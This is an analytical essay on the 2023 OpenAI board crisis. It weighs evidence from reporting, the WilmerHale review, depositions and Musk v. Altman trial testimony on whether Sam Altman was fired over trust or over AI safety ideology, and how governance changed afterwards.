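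Altman came to agree with much of this. In June 2023 he had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, Guest and Meaker asked Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, about the remark. Ord replied that it turned out the board couldn't, "and that was bad". In March 2024, Altman conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure", while defending his decision to fight the dismissal. Because the concession went against his interest, it is some of the best evidence for Roose's claim about power.

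A lawyer for Musk played the clip to the jury in May 2026. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman, questioned afterwards by OpenAI's own lawyer, clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is accurate, but the legal steps reveal little about who was in charge, since the directors signed the papers because the company would have emptied out if they had not.

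Calling the winners "investors" leaves out OpenAI's employees. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, argued in his interview with Wiblin that the staff as a whole now held much of the power, because they could all walk out, whoever sat on the board, and easily find work elsewhere. They also had money at stake, he said. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of around $90 billion, and he doubted that they would have got full value for those shares at Microsoft. On this account, the employees' interests matched the investors' in November 2023 but might not next time, and Labenz urged the staff to think of themselves as the last check on the company.

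Roose's conclusion was popular with people who disliked the outcome. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described OpenAI as still a nonprofit but "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Newton told Klein it was "just a sad story" because idealistic people had joined these companies partly for their unusual structures and had now lost a lot of ground.

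### The new board as a sign of who won

Roose based much of his argument on the new directors' backgrounds. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board when it sold the company to Musk. Roose called Summers "the Ur-capitalist", an economist who considered technological change a net good. He accepted that cautious people might still join the board, but wrote that they would not have a veto or the old board's power to shut the company down in an instant.

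That comparison is slightly off. Toner and McCauley never had such a power by themselves. The reshuffle also didn't take any legal power away from the board, and a majority could still dismiss the chief executive. It changed who the directors were and how likely they were to try that.

Summers's appointment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Altman told Lex Fridman that the old directors had suggested Summers, whereas Altman had proposed Taylor even before that weekend. If this is right, the people who had just fired Altman considered Summers, the "Ur-capitalist", an acceptable check on him. They may have wanted a director with enough standing to resist Altman, and Klein mentioned hearing the argument that the new board would be better able to do so. Altman himself did not rejoin the board until March 2024, when three new directors also joined.

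At the trial, Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that his terms for returning had included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. A board negotiated in a few days under the threat of mass resignation could not have been independent of the people making the threat. Altman more or less admitted this to Fridman when he said that nobody has time to design a rigorous process "on the battlefield".

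Roose had also expected Microsoft to gain influence, possibly with a board seat. Microsoft got a nonvoting seat, and the board's expansion in March 2024 gave investors no seats. An analysis quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* treated the seat as minor compared with the leverage that large technology companies already had over AI, which requires enormous amounts of data and computing power. The events of November 2023 fit that view, since Microsoft greatly influenced the result without having a seat.

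### Whether restraint through governance was over

OpenAI soon seemed likely to prove the forecast right. Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) reports that the new board said the mission would need far more capital. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the company's original restructuring plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that mostly made grants. The nonprofit's board would then have lost the power to fire Altman, which it had used in November 2023.

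The plan did not go through. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity, rejected it, and in May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring completed that October left the nonprofit with these powers:

| Feature | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Legal form of the company | Public benefit corporation |
| Mission | Comes before profit on safety and security issues |
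| Company directors | The nonprofit's board can appoint and dismiss them, through a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit has direct power through a safety and security committee |
| Nonprofit's stake | 26 percent (Microsoft has 27 percent) |

Two years after Roose called Anthropic's legal form a vestige, OpenAI adopted it too. Anthropic has had this form since its founding, while OpenAI moved to it from a structure that was stricter on paper, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI became more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* covered what the nonprofit lost in the deal, the "super-profits", or returns above a cap on what investors could earn. Roose forecast that this kind of control would fade away, but public officials preserved it, a possibility he had not considered.

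It is unclear how much the nonprofit's control would matter in practice. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's board, but the two have almost the same directors, who would largely be dismissing themselves. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, discussed with 80,000 Hours whether the safety committee would ever use its powers. Luciano-Adams quoted one of Musk's lawyers, who called the nonprofit of 2018 to 2024 "an illusion" with no employees, and OpenAI's lawyer, who told reporters outside the courtroom that the company had created one of the largest charities in history. Neither description shows whether the nonprofit could overrule the company in a crisis. The new arrangement also doesn't stop the staff from leaving together, which is how the board lost in 2023. The company is now valued at $852 billion, more than nine times the figure Labenz mentioned.

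Anthropic is stronger evidence against the forecast. Roose presented it as a leftover, but it is now one of the leading AI developers. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, described it working with top cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws that its Claude Mythos model had found. Its unusual structure clearly did not keep it from competing. It is harder to know whether the structure has ever restrained it, because nobody has tried to push what Roose, talking to Klein, called its "big red shut it all down button".

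Fear of AI also persisted at the top of the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed the call. In November, Amodei followed his call with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which opposed a general pause but proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

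These calls count against "Full speed ahead" as a description of what the industry's leaders want. They do much less to weaken Roose's narrower point about corporate governance, because Amodei was asking the government to impose the restraint. Klein had argued for that in November 2023, calling the job too important to leave to corporations "no matter their internal structures", and Altman told Fridman that governments needed to set the rules. A company also gives up little by backing a slowdown that would bind its competitors equally. In the terms of Toner's paper, Altman's support would become a costly signal only if OpenAI gave something up for it, for example by holding back a model it could have sold.

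## Later evidence on why the board acted

Eight days after Ezra Klein said that safety had clearly not caused the board's break with Altman, the Times published the longer account of the crisis that the Star-Advertiser reprinted. The account drew on interviews with more than 25 people and began by reporting that Sutskever and the three independent directors believed Altman had been dishonest and should no longer run the company. But a few paragraphs later, the reporters called the firing the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige.

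Most of the new reporting better fits the first of those descriptions. Three people told the Times that the board worried Altman was not sharing all his plans for an AI chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East that September. Two people said Sutskever believed Altman was bad-mouthing the board to executives. Hours after the firing, the directors told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no.

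The negotiations also fit poorly with the view that the dispute was about the pace of AI. By Sunday 19 November, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were open to Altman's return if both sides could agree on new directors, and they wanted directors who could control him. If they had fired him to slow the company down, they would have had little reason to accept his return. But they were under enormous pressure by then, so the concession is only moderate evidence of what they had wanted on Friday.

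### The WilmerHale review

Altman agreed to an independent investigation as part of the deal for his return. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because of a "loss of trust" in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This was a much broader denial of the ideological explanation than Shear's, which had ruled out only a "specific" disagreement on safety.

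WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately described its reasons. But it found that the directors had rushed, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

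OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check which incidents the lawyers examined. The company also had an interest in the result, since it sells AI to businesses and announced Altman's return to the board together with the findings. The denial that product safety was involved served that interest. The finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately is more credible because it did not help the company.

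Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### Toner's examples and Hagey's reconstruction

Toner first gave examples publicly in May 2024, on The TED AI Show. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. In the extract posted as *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Hetzner reported that she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said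 all four had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

She was defending her own decision and was not under oath. The ChatGPT example is also less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI had intended the release as a low-key research preview. But Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication with the board. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit.

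In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders, according to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Summaries by Zvi and in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* include these allegations:

- **Safety approvals:** Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner discovered that it had approved only one.
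- **India:** Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- **Startup Fund:** Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. He said the arrangement was temporary and that he did not benefit from it.
- **Research:** He promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct the company's research.
- **Murati:** After she criticised his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not take her feedback to the board.

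The first two allegations involve safety procedures, but none is a complaint that OpenAI was building AI too fast. Hagey also gave the control explanation some support, describing "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*.

Her reconstruction also helps explain the directors' silence. Much of their evidence came from Murati, and they said little largely to protect her. They did not explain the firing even to Murati when they made her interim chief executive. The public therefore had no examples of dishonesty to weigh against the story about effective altruism.

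### Sutskever's memo

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described the document behind many of these allegations. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. Its first page said that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". When the lawyer questioning him asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

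The independent directors had asked Sutskever for the memo, and he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who had no known role in effective altruism. Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley that year, and had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy. It seems unlikely that an ideological movement had brought this group together.

Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him reasons to protect OpenAI, so his criticism of its chief executive deserves more weight, although he now runs a competing AI company.

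The memo has a serious weakness as evidence against Altman. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with several of the people they concerned. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Zvi suspects that Murati was also a key source for Hagey. If so, Hagey's account and the memo partly rest on the same source. The memo is still very good evidence of what the directors had been reading before they voted, even where it may be wrong about Altman.

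Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reexamined the firing in a New Yorker investigation of about 16,000 words in April 2026, which they discussed with Lawfare in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026), the investigation opened with Sutskever's doubt that Altman should have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than people. The doubt is about Altman's character, but it would matter far less to someone who did not think such a system could be dangerous.

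### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's side had an interest in showing that the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, and OpenAI in making the old directors look incompetent or partisan, but the witnesses were under oath. The table gives the main testimony about the firing from Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), The Mendocino Voice (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

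| Witness | Interest | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Runs a competing AI company | Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, but she wanted him to stay |
| Toner | Voted to fire Altman, then lost her seat | The decision began with Sutskever's approach to her; the concerns were honesty, candour and resistance to oversight |
| McCauley | Voted to fire Altman, then lost her seat | The directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" |
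| Sutskever | Runs a competing AI company | He wrote the memo, and later backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed |
| Altman | Musk wanted him removed from OpenAI's leadership | "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" |

Murati is probably the most useful of these witnesses. She had opposed the firing, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company would fall apart, so she had no past vote to defend. However, she now competes with Altman. Her testimony also bears on the Times's reporting. Fortune (2024) noted that the paper had reported her complaints to the board about Altman's management, and that she denied making them. It is still unclear how directly she complained, but the substance of the report has held up well. Sutskever used her screenshots in his memo and testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for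 a long time", according to Reuters.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal. The verdict settled nothing about the firing, and even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and might not have explained why four directors voted as they did in November 2023.

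### The best case for the ideological explanation

The four directors did worry about powerful AI. The Times reported in December 2023 that Sutskever had become afraid the technology could wipe out humanity. Two people familiar with some directors' thinking said those directors worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with building AI safely. The paper also described Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley as "united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans". That concern distinguishes them from Altman less than it seems to, since OpenAI's declared purpose was to build such a system.

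Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission is stronger evidence. She was replying to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had just told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." In his deposition, Sutskever gave only the gist of her reply and said she had put it even more directly. But Kwon was using the company's survival as an argument for reversing the decision, and her answer does not show that anybody fired Altman to bring the company down.

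In his deposition, Sutskever described a less familiar episode that better supports the ideological explanation. That weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed the keenest. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

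So three of the directors were willing at least to consider handing OpenAI to a competitor that Toner had praised for its restraint. This is a good starting point for the argument that the firing was about safety. But the talks took place after the vote, when the company was in revolt and the directors urgently needed someone to run it, so a merger could have been a rescue plan. Sutskever's testimony gives no sign that they had discussed it before they fired Altman.

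### Where safety enters the trust explanation

One allegation involves both safety and honesty. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip that review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

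Sutskever's memo contains the same allegation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, the company's head lawyer denied saying any such thing. Zvi thought skipping the review was "not crazy", but lying about the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. Sutskever did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati and had not asked the lawyer. A misunderstanding between Altman and Murati is therefore hard to rule out, although she plainly did not think it was one.

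A director could object to such a lie without believing that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said at the trial that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the facts, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman lied. But it shows how WilmerHale could attribute the firing to lost trust and rule out product safety concerns as a cause, even though some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews.

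Concern about AI could also have made the directors less tolerant of dishonesty. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety. Accurate reports from the chief executive matter more each year to a director who expects the technology to become very dangerous. Effective altruism may have influenced Toner and McCauley in this way. This claim is much weaker than the ideological explanation, which is true only if they wanted slower or more cautious development than Altman did.

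### Who promoted the story of an EA coup

According to Hagey's excerpt, the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman at a dinner before the firing that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Zvi thinks such warnings made Altman paranoid enough to mislead the board and try to remove Toner. If so, the story later used to explain the crisis had helped cause it. No published evidence shows what effect the dinner had on Altman.

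On the day of the firing, an employee shouted "This is a coup" at the directors. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them of "an evil coup". Her account of the calls was second-hand, and calling the firing a coup does not explain the motive for it, but commentators soon proposed one. After Khosla blamed the directors' "religion", The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* attributed the "coup" to a "reactionary ideology" that everyone behind it seemed to share. The New Yorker later described Chris Lehane, a political strategist who advised Altman, as one of those who had promoted the story of an EA coup.

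In October 2025, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever at his deposition about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, the foundation's link to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These questions could suggest a conflict of interest to a jury. But a year and a half earlier, OpenAI had accepted a review that attributed the firing to a loss of trust. In 2026, City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, was still describing the firing as an EA coup.

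Zvi, who rejects this story, blames its spread largely on Altman's allies and on people hostile to anyone who fears losing control of AI. He argues that if Hagey's facts are right, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. There are at least two other possibilities. The directors may have honestly believed claims they hadn't checked properly, as Sutskever's reliance on Murati suggests. Or the claims may have been true and the board free to fire Altman or keep him, which is roughly what WilmerHale found.

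Zvi clearly sympathizes with the directors who fired Altman, but his view of effective altruism's role does not depend on their word. WilmerHale, working for a new board that went on to express full confidence in Altman, also found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had led to the firing.
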